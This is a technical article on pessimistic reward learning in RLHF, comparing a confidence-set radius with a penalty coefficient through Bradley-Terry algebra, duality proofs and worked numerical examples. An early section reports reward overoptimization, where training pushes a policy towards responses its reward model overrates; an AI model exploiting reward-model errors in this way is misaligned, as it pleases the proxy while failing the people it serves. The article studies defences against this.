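# Confidence-set radius and penalty coefficient in pessimistic reward learning from preferences

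## Two ways to find the worst reward that still fits the comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. People read a prompt and two responses, then pick the response they prefer. A reward model, usually a second neural network, learns from many such choices to give any response a numerical score. A training algorithm then adjusts the language model until its responses score well. Researchers call the language model a policy, written π, which is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt.

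Because the comparisons are finite in number, the reward model is wrong in places, and training can push the policy towards those places. One remedy, called pessimism, is to judge each policy by the worst reward function that still fits the comparisons tolerably well, and to keep the policy that scores best. This can be done with a hard limit, called the radius, on how much worse than the best fit a reward function may explain the data. Another way is to apply a penalty for each unit of worse fit, with the size of the penalty set by a coefficient. The radius and the coefficient are related, but no fixed formula converts one into the other.

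### From choices to a reward function

The usual bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If a reward function r gives response a the score r(a) and response b the score r(b), people prefer a to b with probability

σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Equal scores make the choice a coin toss. A lead of 1.10 means that a wins three times in four.

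For any candidate r one can compute how probable it makes the choices that people really made. The comparisons are independent, so their probabilities multiply, and logarithms turn the product into a sum. The loss of r is that sum with the sign reversed:

L(r) = − Σ log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), over all N comparisons.

The maximum-likelihood reward r̂ is the function with the smallest loss L among those the reward model can represent. Any other r has a lower log-likelihood, and its excess loss e(r) = L(r) − L(r̂) is the difference. An excess loss of 1 means that the observed choices are about 2.7 times less probable under r than under r̂.

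A case small enough to check by hand has one prompt, three responses a, b and c, and eight comparisons, all between a and b. Response a wins six of them. The loss depends only on the lead d = r(a) − r(b). The best fit has σ(d) = 6/8, so d = ln 3 ≈ 1.10 and the loss is 4.50. A reward that scores a and b equally gives each outcome probability 1/2, so its loss is 8 ln 2 ≈ 5.55 and its excess loss is 1.05. Eight comparisons are weak evidence, so a reward with no difference between a and b still fits them fairly well.

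Response c does not appear in the data. Its score can take any value without changing the loss, so r̂(c) is whatever the network extrapolates.

### Why optimization finds the errors

A reward model can predict held-out comparisons well and still be a poor target for training, because the policy can move away from the responses that were compared. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that the optimized policy may put probability on outputs that were rare or absent in the preference data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as a distribution shift, in which optimization evaluates the reward in regions that the comparisons barely constrain. There is also a selection effect, because the algorithm looks for the response with the highest estimated reward, and among many responses with poorly known scores, that response is more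 likely than most to be overestimated.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example. A generator produces three responses with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60% acceptability and 40% a spurious score, which is high enough for the rare response to rank first. The reward looks sound on ordinary output because it ranks the two common responses correctly and the third rarely appears. RLHF usually includes a KL penalty, with weight β, on the policy's divergence from a reference policy. The optimal policy then multiplies each original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the response's reward, and rescales. If the rare response's reward is 0.1 higher than the best response's, then at β = 0.02 its probability relative to the best response rises by a factor of about 148, from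 odds of roughly 1:25 to 6:1.

The failure can also occur without a spurious feature, when a response is missing from the comparisons. In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) consider a dataset with one comparison, in which a beats b, and a third response c that is actually the worst. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, reaches its minimum loss whenever the policy never outputs b, regardless of how often it outputs a or c. A policy that outputs a half the time and c the other half therefore minimizes DPO's loss.

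*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the best-known empirical finding, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, that optimizing an imperfect reward model can eventually lower performance under a stronger "gold-standard" one. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with a one-billion-parameter model trained to summarize posts. Before reinforcement learning, a judge model preferred its summaries to human-written ones 25.6% of the time. Training against the plain learned reward with no KL penalty cut that to 7.2%. With the KL penalty the figure was 40.2%, and with a pessimistic reward and no KL penalty it was 40.8%. The difference between the last two figures is too small to mean much, but the drop to 7.2% is large, and in this experiment either safeguard was enough to prevent it.

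### Only differences in reward are learnable

The Bradley-Terry probability depends only on the difference r(a) − r(b), so adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt changes no probability. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) describes this as invariance to a common shift, and *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) concludes that no unique reward maximizes the likelihood unless one fixes the score of some reference action.

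The ambiguity is harmless in ordinary RLHF because adding a constant to every score does not change which response scores best. In pessimistic learning, it makes the worst case useless if that means the lowest expected reward among functions that fit the comparisons. Subtracting 100 from every score lowers the expected reward by 100 without changing the fit, and the same is true of any larger number. If the reward class allows shifts of any size, every policy has a worst case of minus infinity. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point for shifts that vary from prompt to prompt, which leave the likelihood unchanged but change the value by the average shift.

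The cure is to measure a policy against a fixed baseline policy. The relative value is

G(π, r) = (expected reward of π under r) − (expected reward of the baseline under r),

and a shift now cancels. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, subtract the baseline for this reason: comparisons can bound the uncertainty in a difference of two rewards but never in a single one. Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, get the same effect by admitting only rewards whose average under a fixed "calibration" policy is zero.

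The choice of baseline affects whether the data constrain a policy's relative value. In the three-response example, a policy that always answers a has relative value d against a baseline that always answers b, and eight comparisons constrain d. Against a baseline that always answers c, its relative value is r(a) − r(c), which no comparison constrains. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the general condition that scores are comparable only between items that similar comparisons connect. If people only compared poems with poems and recipes with recipes, the data would not determine how a poem scores against a recipe. So the baseline has to be covered by the data. Zhan and colleagues recommend the distribution that produced one side of the compared pairs, and Liu and colleagues use the preferred responses in the dataset.

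### The hard limit and the penalty

With G and e defined, both kinds of pessimism fit on a line each. The hard problem is

maximize over π: the minimum of G(π, r) over all r with e(r) ≤ ζ.

The rewards with excess loss at most ζ form the confidence set, and ζ is its radius. For each policy an inner search finds the worst-case reward in the set, and the outer search picks the policy whose worst case is best. Zhan and colleagues build their main algorithm this way. The penalized problem drops the limit and charges for lost fit:

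maximize over π: the minimum over all r of G(π, r) + λ e(r).

Pessimism grows with the radius ζ, because a larger radius admits more rewards and the worst one gets worse. It shrinks as the coefficient λ increases, because a larger λ penalizes poor fit more heavily and keeps the worst-case reward closer to r̂.

In the example, if the policy always answers a and the baseline always answers b, then G = d. At radius ζ = 0, only the best-fitting reward is allowed, and G = 1.10. The smallest allowed d falls to 0.51 at ζ = 0.28 and to 0 at ζ = 1.05. With the penalty, the slope of e with respect to d is 8σ(d) − 6, so G + λe is smallest where 1 + λ(8σ(d) − 6) = 0. This gives σ(d) = 5/8 and d = 0.51 for λ = 1, and σ(d) = 1/2 and d = 0 for λ = 1/2. So here a coefficient of 1 gives the same reward as a radius of 0.28, and a coefficient of 1/2 gives the same reward as a radius of 1.05.

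Now let the policy always answer c, and let rewards range from 0 to 5. The data place no lower bound on r(c), so the worst case sets it to 0. Even at ζ = 0, r(b) can be as high as 3.90, with r(a) at 5, which gives the policy a relative value of −3.90. Any larger radius or any finite λ lowers this value further. Both versions therefore reject c, whatever the value of r̂(c).

### One trade-off, several conventions

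Published versions of the penalized problem put the coefficient in different places, and some average the loss over comparisons where others sum it. Liu and colleagues weight the value rather than the loss. Leaving out their KL term, which does not contain r and so cannot affect the choice of worst-case reward, they minimize

η G(π, r) + L(r)/N.

Dividing by η changes the size of the objective but not the r that minimizes it, and gives G(π, r) + L(r)/(ηN). Replacing L(r) by e(r) only subtracts a constant. Therefore

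λ = 1/(ηN).

In the example N is 8, so λ = 1/2 corresponds to η = 1/4. A larger η means more pessimism. Mei and colleagues also weight the value, using a coefficient α, but they pair it with the summed loss, so λ = 1/α and α = ηN. In their theory α = √N, and in the theorem of Liu and colleagues η is proportional to 1/√N, so λ shrinks as 1/√N in both.

| Source | What the inner problem minimizes over r | Equivalent λ | Effect of raising the source's coefficient |
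|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | G + β × summed loss | β | less pessimism |
| Liu and colleagues | η × G + average loss | 1/(ηN) | more pessimism |
| Mei and colleagues | α × G + summed loss | 1/α | more pessimism |
| Xu and colleagues | G + β × loss (see below) | β or β/N | less pessimism |

The last row has two entries because the paper supports two readings of the loss. Xu and colleagues define it as a sum over the dataset, which would make λ = β. But the β in their theorem is exactly the reciprocal of the η used by Liu and colleagues, whose proof they follow, and that is only correct if the loss is an average. Their description of the training step, which averages over a mini-batch, also suggests an average. Their experiments used β = 10, so with a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, for example, λ would be 10 if the loss is a sum and 0.001 if it is an average.

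Zhan and colleagues make a similar slip in the appendix that explains how to run the penalized version. Their objective sums the loss over all N comparisons, but their gradient estimate uses one comparison drawn at random. The estimate needs a factor of N to be unbiased, and the printed formula omits it. Implementing the formula as printed therefore gives λ = β/N.

The papers also use β for different quantities. Zhan and Xu use it for the loss coefficient, Liu and Mei use it for the KL coefficient, and *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) uses it for the confidence radius. From here on, β always means the KL coefficient.

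### What a replacement would need

Zhan and colleagues choose the radius ζ so that the true reward lies in the confidence set with a stated probability, and ζ depends on how rich the reward class is. For a finite class, *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* gives a radius of the order of log(number of candidate rewards / permitted failure probability). *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) applies the same idea to rewards that are linear in a fixed set of features, taking the worst reward in a region around the maximum-likelihood fit.

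The radius is hard to compute with. Zhan and colleagues call their own planning step "computationally hard in general", and Mei and colleagues say that confidence intervals for arbitrary neural networks are extremely difficult to construct. One reason for the difficulty is that e(r) ≤ ζ limits a total over the whole dataset, so it can't be checked on a small batch of comparisons. A penalty has no threshold to check and is a sum with one term per comparison, so ordinary stochastic gradient descent can handle it. This is why Zhan and colleagues offer the penalized problem as the practical form of their algorithm.

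Replacing the radius ζ with a penalty coefficient λ requires a rule for choosing the coefficient, which Zhan and colleagues do not supply. Mei and colleagues come closer to showing why such a rule is difficult to find. When they rewrite their penalized problem with a hard constraint, the radius becomes δ(π, α), which depends on the policy as well as the coefficient. A fixed λ may therefore require rewards to fit the comparisons more closely for some policies than for others, whereas a fixed ζ sets the same requirement for all of them. This raises the question of when the two methods still select the same worst-case reward, and what goes wrong when they do not.

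## When a coefficient and a radius select the same reward

For a fixed policy and any reward class, every penalty coefficient that yields a worst-case reward corresponds to some radius. Conversely, every positive radius corresponds to some coefficient if the reward class is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its reward functions. The class of all functions with values between 0 and 5 is convex, and so is the class of linear functions of fixed features with bounded weights. The functions that a neural network of fixed size can represent usually do not form a convex class, so a radius may have no matching coefficient.

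While the policy stays fixed, the relative value G(π, r) depends only on the reward, so G(r) is enough.

### From a coefficient to a radius

Take any λ > 0 and let r₁ be a reward that minimizes G + λe. Call its excess loss ζ₁ = e(r₁). Then r₁ is also a worst-case reward within radius ζ₁. If it were not, some other reward r₂ would satisfy e(r₂) ≤ ζ₁ and G(r₂) < G(r₁), and then

G(r₂) + λe(r₂) < G(r₁) + λe(r₁),

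which contradicts the choice of r₁.

The argument does not rely on convexity, smoothness or any property of the Bradley-Terry model. *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* (Everett, 1963) makes the general point that multipliers work for arbitrary functions on arbitrary sets. It calls the method "fail-safe" because anything the method finds solves some constrained problem, though it may not find a solution for the intended constraint.

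That is the catch here too. The radius ζ₁ is the effective radius of the penalized problem, and one learns it only after solving. What one does know beforehand is the direction in which it moves. Suppose r₁ is optimal for λ₁ and r₂ for a larger λ₂. Each does at least as well as the other under its own coefficient:

G(r₁) + λ₁e(r₁) ≤ G(r₂) + λ₁e(r₂),

G(r₂) + λ₂e(r₂) ≤ G(r₁) + λ₂e(r₁).

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(e(r₂) − e(r₁)) ≤ 0, so e(r₂) ≤ e(r₁) when λ₂ > λ₁. A larger coefficient therefore never gives a larger effective radius. For a fixed policy, one can search for a target radius by bisecting on the coefficient and solving the penalized problem at each step, as long as some coefficient reaches the target.

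### The trade-off curve

To see which radii a coefficient can reach, plot every reward in the class as a point, with its excess loss e(r) on the horizontal axis and its relative value G(r) on the vertical axis. The trade-off curve

v(ζ) = the minimum of G(r) over all r with e(r) ≤ ζ

bounds this cloud of points from below. It never rises as the radius grows.

On the same plot, all points with the same value of G + λe lie on a straight line of slope −λ. The penalized problem minimizes G + λe, so its solution is the reward at the point where the lowest such line touches the cloud. A steep line touches near the left edge, at small excess loss, and a shallow line touches further right. If the curve has a dent, no λ selects the rewards inside it, because a line moving up from below touches the curve on either side of the dent first.

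With a convex reward class there are no dents. Take a worst-case reward r₁ at radius ζ₁ and another, r₂, at radius ζ₂, and average them with weights μ and 1 − μ. The average belongs to the class. Its relative value is exactly μG(r₁) + (1 − μ)G(r₂), because expected reward is linear in the reward function. Its excess loss is at most μζ₁ + (1 − μ)ζ₂, because the Bradley-Terry loss is convex: each comparison contributes −log σ(z), where z is the difference between two scores, and the second derivative of that term is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which is positive. So

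v(μζ₁ + (1 − μ)ζ₂) ≤ μv(ζ₁) + (1 − μ)v(ζ₂),

and the curve is convex. Fest, Heikkilä and colleagues (2022), in *On a fixed-point continuation method for a convex optimization problem*, prove this for any pair of convex functions. They also show that when both functions are differentiable, the curve's slope at the penalized solution is −λ.

Fest and colleagues also describe a way to trace the curve with less computation than solving from scratch at each coefficient. The method starts with a large λ and lowers it slightly at every optimizer step. They prove that the iterates converge to the solution for the final coefficient, provided the coefficients approach their limit fast enough. They also expect each iterate along the way to lie close to the curve, but their theorems do not cover this.

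### From a radius to a coefficient

Fix a radius ζ > 0, let the reward class be convex, and let r* be a worst-case reward within that radius. Assume v is finite, which holds when rewards are bounded.

A convex curve has a supporting line at every interior point of its domain, a line that touches the curve there and stays on or below it everywhere else. The curve v exists for all radii from 0 upwards, so any ζ > 0 is an interior point. Because v never rises, the slope of the line is zero or negative. Write it as −λ*. Then for every radius t ≥ 0,

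v(t) ≥ v(ζ) − λ*(t − ζ).

Any reward r in the class has G(r) ≥ v(e(r)), by the definition of v. Putting t = e(r) into the inequality and rearranging gives

G(r) + λ*e(r) ≥ v(ζ) + λ*ζ.

The worst-case reward r* has G(r*) = v(ζ) and e(r*) ≤ ζ, so the total G(r*) + λ*e(r*) is at most v(ζ) + λ*ζ. Every reward has a total of at least v(ζ) + λ*ζ, so r* minimizes G + λ*e. If λ* is positive, then e(r*) = ζ, because a smaller e(r*) would put the total below this bound.

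Slater's condition rules out a vertical supporting line. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, state it as the existence of a point that strictly satisfies the constraint. The maximum-likelihood reward r̂ is such a point because its excess loss is 0, which is below the limit ζ. Where the curve is differentiable, its tangent is the only supporting line, so the multiplier is minus the slope, λ* = −v′(ζ). This multiplier is the rate at which the worst-case relative value falls as the allowed loss in log-likelihood increases.

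At ζ = 0 the constraint has no slack, and the result can fail. With a finite coefficient, the solution to the penalized problem usually fits slightly worse in exchange for a lower value, so no finite λ returns the best-fitting reward. *Lagrange duality for the Morozov principle* (2014) gives a related warning about inverse problems, in which one reconstructs a signal from indirect measurements and decides in advance how far the reconstruction may miss the data. Duality supplies the coefficient for a prescribed tolerance, but the equivalence does not extend to stability. If the tolerance is the smallest attainable misfit, the constrained version can keep all the instability of the original problem. The constrained and penalized versions may therefore agree on one dataset but respond differently when the data change.

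Zhan and colleagues introduce their free coefficient as a Lagrange multiplier. The full Lagrangian of the hard problem is G + λ(e − ζ), and the multiplier is the λ that maximizes the Lagrangian's minimum over r. Their printed objective omits both the radius ζ and the maximization over λ. For a fixed λ, dropping the constant λζ does not change which reward the inner search selects, but it removes the only term that tied the coefficient to the radius.

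### Seventy wins in a hundred

Suppose people compare responses a and b 100 times and a wins 70. The policy always plays a and the baseline always plays b, so G is the lead d = r(a) − r(b). The loss and its slope are

L(d) = 100 ln(1 + exp(d)) − 70d,

L′(d) = 100σ(d) − 70.

The slope is zero where σ(d) = 0.7, so the best fit is d = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.847, with a loss of 61.09.

A radius of 2 admits every reward with a loss up to 63.09. The smallest lead that qualifies is d ≈ 0.422, under which a beats b about 60% of the time instead of 70%. The slope of the loss there is 100 × 0.604 − 70 ≈ −9.61, so lowering the lead from there raises the loss by about 9.61 units of log-likelihood per unit of lead. The trade-off curve gives the smallest lead as a function of the loss, so its slope is the reciprocal, −1/9.61. This gives λ* ≈ 0.104, or η = 1/(λ*N) ≈ 0.096 in the convention that weights the value instead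 of the loss.

As a check, minimizing d + 0.104e(d) means solving 1 + 0.104(100σ(d) − 70) = 0, which gives σ(d) ≈ 0.604 and d ≈ 0.42 again. The same calculation at other radii gives this table.

| Radius ζ | Worst-case lead d | Matching λ | Matching η |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.632 | 0.213 | 0.047 |
| 1 | 0.544 | 0.149 | 0.067 |
| 2 | 0.422 | 0.104 | 0.096 |
| 4 | 0.251 | 0.073 | 0.138 |
| 8.23 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.200 |

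Quadrupling the radius from 0.5 to 2 roughly halves the coefficient. Near the best fit of 0.847, the excess loss grows with the square of the distance from that fit, so its slope grows with the square root of the radius.

One can also read the table from right to left. *A Variational View on Statistical Multiscale Estimation* (2021) shows that, for convex problems, the hard limit and the penalty are also equivalent to limiting the other quantity, which here means capping the relative value and finding the best fit under the cap. The strength of the data's support for a is then the excess loss of the best-fitting reward under which a has no lead over b. That excess loss is 8.23, so this reward makes the observed choices about 3,700 times less probable than the unconstrained best fit does.

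Any coefficient λ ≥ 0 gives a lower bound on the worst case v(ζ), even if it does not match the radius ζ. The bound is the minimum of G + λe, minus λζ. Boyd and Vandenberghe call this weak duality, and it holds with or without convexity. With λ = 0.149, which belongs to radius 1, the minimum is 0.693, and the bound for radius 2 is 0.693 − 0.298 = 0.395. The true worst case is 0.422, which the bound reaches only with the coefficient that matches radius 2.

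If the coefficient λ is 1/70 or less and scores are unbounded, there is no worst-case reward and so no effective radius to report. Lowering d by one unit always reduces the log-likelihood by less than 70, because only the 70 comparisons that a won become less likely. The penalty for each unit is therefore always smaller than the gain, and the search lowers d indefinitely. A hard limit of any finite size would prevent this, because the data bound the lead between a and b.

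### Kinks and straight stretches

In the table each radius has one coefficient and each coefficient has one radius. Neither half of that is guaranteed by convexity alone.

Suppose response a is a corrected version of b, and the designer admits only rewards that score a at least as high as b. The class is still convex. The curve falls as before until the lead reaches 0 at ζ = 8.23, then stays flat. Its slope jumps from −0.05 to 0 at that radius, so the curve has a kink, and every line through the kink with a slope between those two values supports the curve. All coefficients from 0 to 0.05 therefore select the same reward, and lowering λ from 0.05 to 0.001 adds no pessimism. Because the curve is flat beyond the kink, every radius above 8.23 has λ* = 0, which is why a large radius may have no matching positive coefficient.

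The opposite case is a straight stretch of the curve, where one coefficient matches many radii. If an excess loss of 10 × |d − 0.85| replaces the Bradley-Terry loss, the curve becomes the straight line v(ζ) = 0.85 − ζ/10. At λ = 0.1 the penalized objective is d + |d − 0.85|, which equals 0.85 for every d up to 0.85, so the worst-case rewards of all radii tie. A slightly larger λ selects the best fit, and a slightly smaller one selects the lowest lead that the class allows. No coefficient therefore selects only the worst-case reward for radius 2. *Sharp recovery bounds for convex demixing, with applications* (2012) notes the same risk in separating two superimposed signals, where the penalized problem may have strictly more optimal points than the constrained one even at the best coefficient.

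The Bradley-Terry loss rules out ties of this kind when the reward class is convex and λ is positive. Suppose two rewards both minimized G + λe but gave some pair in the data different differences in score. Their average would have the average of their relative values, but its excess loss would be below the average of theirs because −log σ(z) is strictly convex. Its objective would then be lower than the minimum, which is impossible. So all minimizers give the same difference in score to every compared pair, and they have the same excess loss and relative value. They can differ only in ways that affect neither, such as the score of a response that appears in no comparison and that neither the policy nor the baseline produces.

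This fills a small gap in the general statements of the equivalence. *Non-Sparse Regularization for Multiple Kernel Learning* (2010), in an appendix on classifier training, and Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, both state that the penalized and constrained problems have the same optimal solutions. Their proofs show that a given solution of one problem also solves the other, which leaves open whether the penalized problem has extra solutions at other radii. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, get uniqueness by requiring the objective to be strictly convex. That condition fails here because G is linear in the reward. The strict convexity comes from the loss instead, and at a matched positive coefficient it makes the two sets of worst-case rewards identical.

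### Letting the policy move

So far λ* belongs to one policy. In pessimistic training the policy changes too, and the full problem is a game in which the policy tries to raise G and the reward tries to lower it. A solution of the hard game is a saddle point: a pair (π*, r*) in which π* is a best policy under r*, and r* is a worst-case reward for π* within the radius. In symbols,

G(π, r*) ≤ G(π*, r*) ≤ G(π*, r)

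for every policy π and every r with e(r) ≤ ζ.

If the reward class is convex, such a pair is a saddle point of the penalized game for some coefficient λ*. The result for fixed policies, applied to π*, gives a λ* for which r* minimizes G(π*, r) + λ*e(r) over the whole class, which is the reward's half of the saddle-point condition. The policy's half follows from adding the constant λ*e(r*) to both sides of the left-hand inequality. Because the penalty does not depend on π, π* is still a best policy under r*.

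Therefore π* solves the penalized training problem. For any other policy π, the penalized worst case is at most G(π, r*) + λ*e(r*), because the inner search includes r*. This bound is at most G(π*, r*) + λ*e(r*), the penalized worst case of π*. Conversely, a saddle point of the penalized game is a saddle point of the hard game with radius e(r*), and this direction does not require convexity. These results also hold with a KL penalty on the policy.

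The argument assumes that a saddle point exists, which normally requires the set of policies to be convex as well. Le and colleagues obtain a convex set by allowing mixtures, in which one policy is drawn at random from several and followed. A mixture's expected reward is the weighted average of its members' expected rewards. Liu and colleagues let the policy be any distribution over the responses that the reference policy can produce, and these distributions already form a convex set. They prove that the order of maximization and minimization in their penalized game does not matter if the reward class is convex and compact, and they use this result to derive a simpler training objective.

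In the earlier example with 100 comparisons, suppose the policy plays a with probability p and b otherwise, so G = p × d. With radius 2, the worst-case lead is d = 0.422 for every positive p. Because this lead is positive, the best policy has p = 1. The penalized game with λ = 0.104 has the same solution, p = 1 and d = 0.422.

The two games differ before the policy gets there. At p = 1/2, lowering the lead by one unit reduces G by half a unit but still worsens the fit by the same amount. The penalized search therefore stops earlier, at d = 0.628. The coefficient that is exactly right at the end of training gives an effective radius of about 0.52 here, roughly a quarter of the intended 2. Matching the hard limit at this policy would take λ = 0.052. The difference does no harm in this example, because both versions push p upwards all the way.

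At radius 10, the matching coefficient exists but is useless. The confidence set includes rewards that rank b slightly above a, with leads down to −0.084, so the policy with the best worst case always plays b. That policy is the baseline, and G is 0 under every reward. The multiplier is λ* = 0, which ignores the comparisons entirely. No positive coefficient makes the policy fall back to the baseline completely, as the hard limit does. At p = 0 a worse fit cannot lower G, so the penalized search selects the best-fitting reward. Under that reward a is better than b, and the policy moves towards a. With λ = 0.04, for instance, it settles at p = 0.8, where the worst-case lead is exactly 0.

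### Equal gradients, different values

The radius and penalty versions give the policy the same gradient wherever they select the same reward. By Danskin's theorem, when the worst-case reward r* is unique, one can differentiate the worst-case value with respect to the policy by holding r* fixed. Neither the limit e(r) ≤ ζ nor the penalty λe(r) depends on the policy, so the policy gradient in both versions is the gradient of G(π, r*). The policy update that Zhan and colleagues describe has this form and uses only the current reward. The coefficient enters only the update of the reward model.

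Even when a coefficient and a radius select the same reward, the values of the objectives can differ. At p = 1 in the example, with radius 2 and its matching coefficient, the common ways of writing the problem give these values.

| Objective | Value | Slope with respect to p |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit: G | 0.422 | 0.422 |
| Penalty on excess loss: G + λe | 0.630 | 0.422 |
| Penalty on full loss: G + λL | 6.99 | 0.422 |
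| Weight on value: ηG + L/N | 0.671 | 0.041 |

Only the top row gives a worst-case relative value. The penalized value of 0.630 includes a penalty of 0.208, and Zhan and colleagues use the full loss, which adds another 6.36 that no choice of reward or policy can remove. The bottom row uses the convention of Liu and colleagues without its KL term. The gradient there points the same way but is shorter by the factor η. In a training loop that alternates policy and reward updates, changing η therefore changes the size of the policy's steps as well as the amount of pessimism, unless the learning rate or the optimizer compensates.

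Comparing runs by their penalized objective is also misleading. Because e is never negative, raising λ never lowers the minimum of G + λe for a fixed policy, so the run with weaker pessimism tends to score better. To compare a penalized run with a hard-limited one, an engineer should record G and e separately for the reward that the inner search selected. The value of e is the effective radius, and G is the policy's worst case within that radius.

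## Linear rewards: a penalty on standard deviation or on variance

When rewards are linear in a fixed set of features and the loss is close to quadratic, both kinds of worst case have short formulas that depend only on a policy's relative value under the best-fitting reward and the standard error of that value. The hard limit subtracts a multiple of the standard error from the relative value, and the penalty subtracts a multiple of the squared standard error, so they can rank two policies in opposite orders.

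### The two formulas

A linear reward gives a response the score θᵀφ, where φ is a list of numbers describing the response, called its features, and θ is a list of weights. In a language model, φ is usually the vector the network computes just before its last layer. Let θ̂ be the best-fitting weights and c be the policy's average feature vector minus the baseline's. Then the relative value is G = cᵀθ, and the fitted value is m = cᵀθ̂.

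Near the best fit, the excess loss is approximately

e(θ) ≈ ½ (θ − θ̂)ᵀ H (θ − θ̂),

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at θ̂. Each comparison adds σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) xxᵀ to H, where x is the difference between the two responses' features and z is the difference between their fitted scores. The inverse of H approximates the covariance of the estimated weights, so the standard error of the fitted value is

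s = √(cᵀH⁻¹c).

Now write δ = θ − θ̂ for the change in the weights. The hard limit allows any δ with δᵀHδ ≤ 2ζ. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, cᵀδ is at least −s√(δᵀHδ), and therefore at least −s√(2ζ). The change δ = −(√(2ζ)/s) H⁻¹c attains this bound, so the hard worst case is

m − √(2ζ) · s.

The penalized problem minimizes cᵀδ + (λ/2) δᵀHδ instead. Its gradient, c + λHδ, is zero at δ = −H⁻¹c/λ. That change lowers the relative value by s²/λ and incurs a penalty of s²/(2λ), which leaves a penalized value of

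m − s²/(2λ).

Both searches move the weights in the same direction, −H⁻¹c, and differ only in how far they go. The penalized search stops at an excess loss of s²/(2λ²), which is its effective radius. Setting this equal to ζ gives the multiplier

λ* = s/√(2ζ),

which is also minus the slope of the trade-off curve v(ζ) = m − √(2ζ) · s.

The earlier example of 70 wins in 100 comparisons shows how accurate the approximation is. In that example, H = 100 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 21, so s = 0.218. At radius 2, the formulas give a worst-case lead of 0.411 and a multiplier of 0.109, while the exact values are 0.422 and 0.104. At radius 8.23, they give −0.04 and 0.054, while the exact values are 0 and 0.050.

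Under this formula, a radius of 2 subtracts two standard errors. A radius of 1.92 subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which gives the lower end of the usual 95% confidence interval for a single policy chosen in advance.

### Two policies that change places

Suppose policy A has a fitted value of 1.0 with standard error s = 0.1, and policy B has a fitted value of 2.0 with s = 0.8. If each policy always gives the same response, and people compared that response with the baseline's, these standard errors correspond to about 509 comparisons for A and 15 for B. With ζ = 2, the matching coefficient is 0.1/2 = 0.05 for A and 0.8/2 = 0.4 for B.

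| Policy | Fitted value | s | Hard limit, ζ = 2 | Penalty, λ = 0.4 | Penalty, λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9875 | 0.9 |
| B | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | −4.4 |

The hard limit selects A. The penalty with λ = 0.4 selects B, even though this coefficient gives B exactly the intended radius. This happens because the coefficient gives A an effective radius of only 0.03, and because B's score includes the penalty on B's worst-case reward, 0.4 × 2 = 0.8.

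With λ = 0.05 the choice returns to A, but the effective radius at B is 0.64/(2 × 0.0025) = 128. A reward with that excess loss makes the observed choices e¹²⁸ times less probable than the best fit does, so it hardly fits the data. With the exact Bradley-Terry loss, the reward for B's response falls further, to the lowest score that the class allows, because the response won about 13 of its 15 comparisons and 0.05 is less than 1/13. The same happened with coefficients below 1/70 in the earlier example.

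The quadratic approximation may be inaccurate with only fifteen comparisons, but the reversal also occurs with the exact loss. Under the hard limit, A then scores 0.80 and B about 0.64, so the hard limit still selects A. The coefficient that matches B is about 0.30, which gives penalized scores of 0.98 for A and 1.23 for B, so the penalty still selects B.

A small coefficient is also a risky default, because it can reject a better policy. Let policy C have a fitted value of 2.0 with s = 0.4. Under the hard limit, C scores 1.2 and ranks above A. With λ = 0.05, C's penalized score is 0.4, below A's 0.9, so the penalty rejects C even though C beats A by a clear margin at two standard errors below its fitted value.

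The general reason is that the two methods penalize uncertainty at different rates. Under the hard limit, each additional unit of s lowers a policy's score by √(2ζ). Under the penalty, the score falls at a rate of s/λ, which is low for well-understood policies and high for poorly understood ones. The two rates are equal only at s = λ√(2ζ). Whatever the value of λ, there are pairs of policies on either side of that point that the two methods rank differently.

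This does not contradict the earlier result that a suitable coefficient reproduces the solution of the hard problem, because that result allows mixtures of policies. Suppose the errors in the values of A and B are uncorrelated, and the policy plays B with probability t. Its squared standard error is then 0.01(1 − t)² + 0.64t². The best policy under the hard limit has t = 0.11, where s = 0.126 and λ* = 0.063, and the penalized problem with λ = 0.063 has the same solution. With λ = 0.4, the penalized solution plays B 63% of the time. The right coefficient therefore exists, but computing it requires knowing the solution's standard error.

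### Directions that the comparisons never cover

The formulas assume that H is invertible. It is not if some direction u in weight space satisfies xᵀu = 0 for every compared pair. The weights can then move along u without changing the loss, just as the score of a response that nobody compared can. If the policy differs from the baseline along u, moving the weights this way can lower its relative value without limit, so s is infinite.

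In that case neither the radius ζ nor the coefficient λ has any influence, however small ζ or large λ is. Suppose that 2% of a policy's responses have a feature that the baseline's responses lack, that this feature never differed within a compared pair, and that the class lets the feature's weight range from −5 to 5. Both methods set the weight to −5 and subtract 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 from the policy's value. The only setting that matters is the bound on the weight, which the designer chose without evidence from the data.

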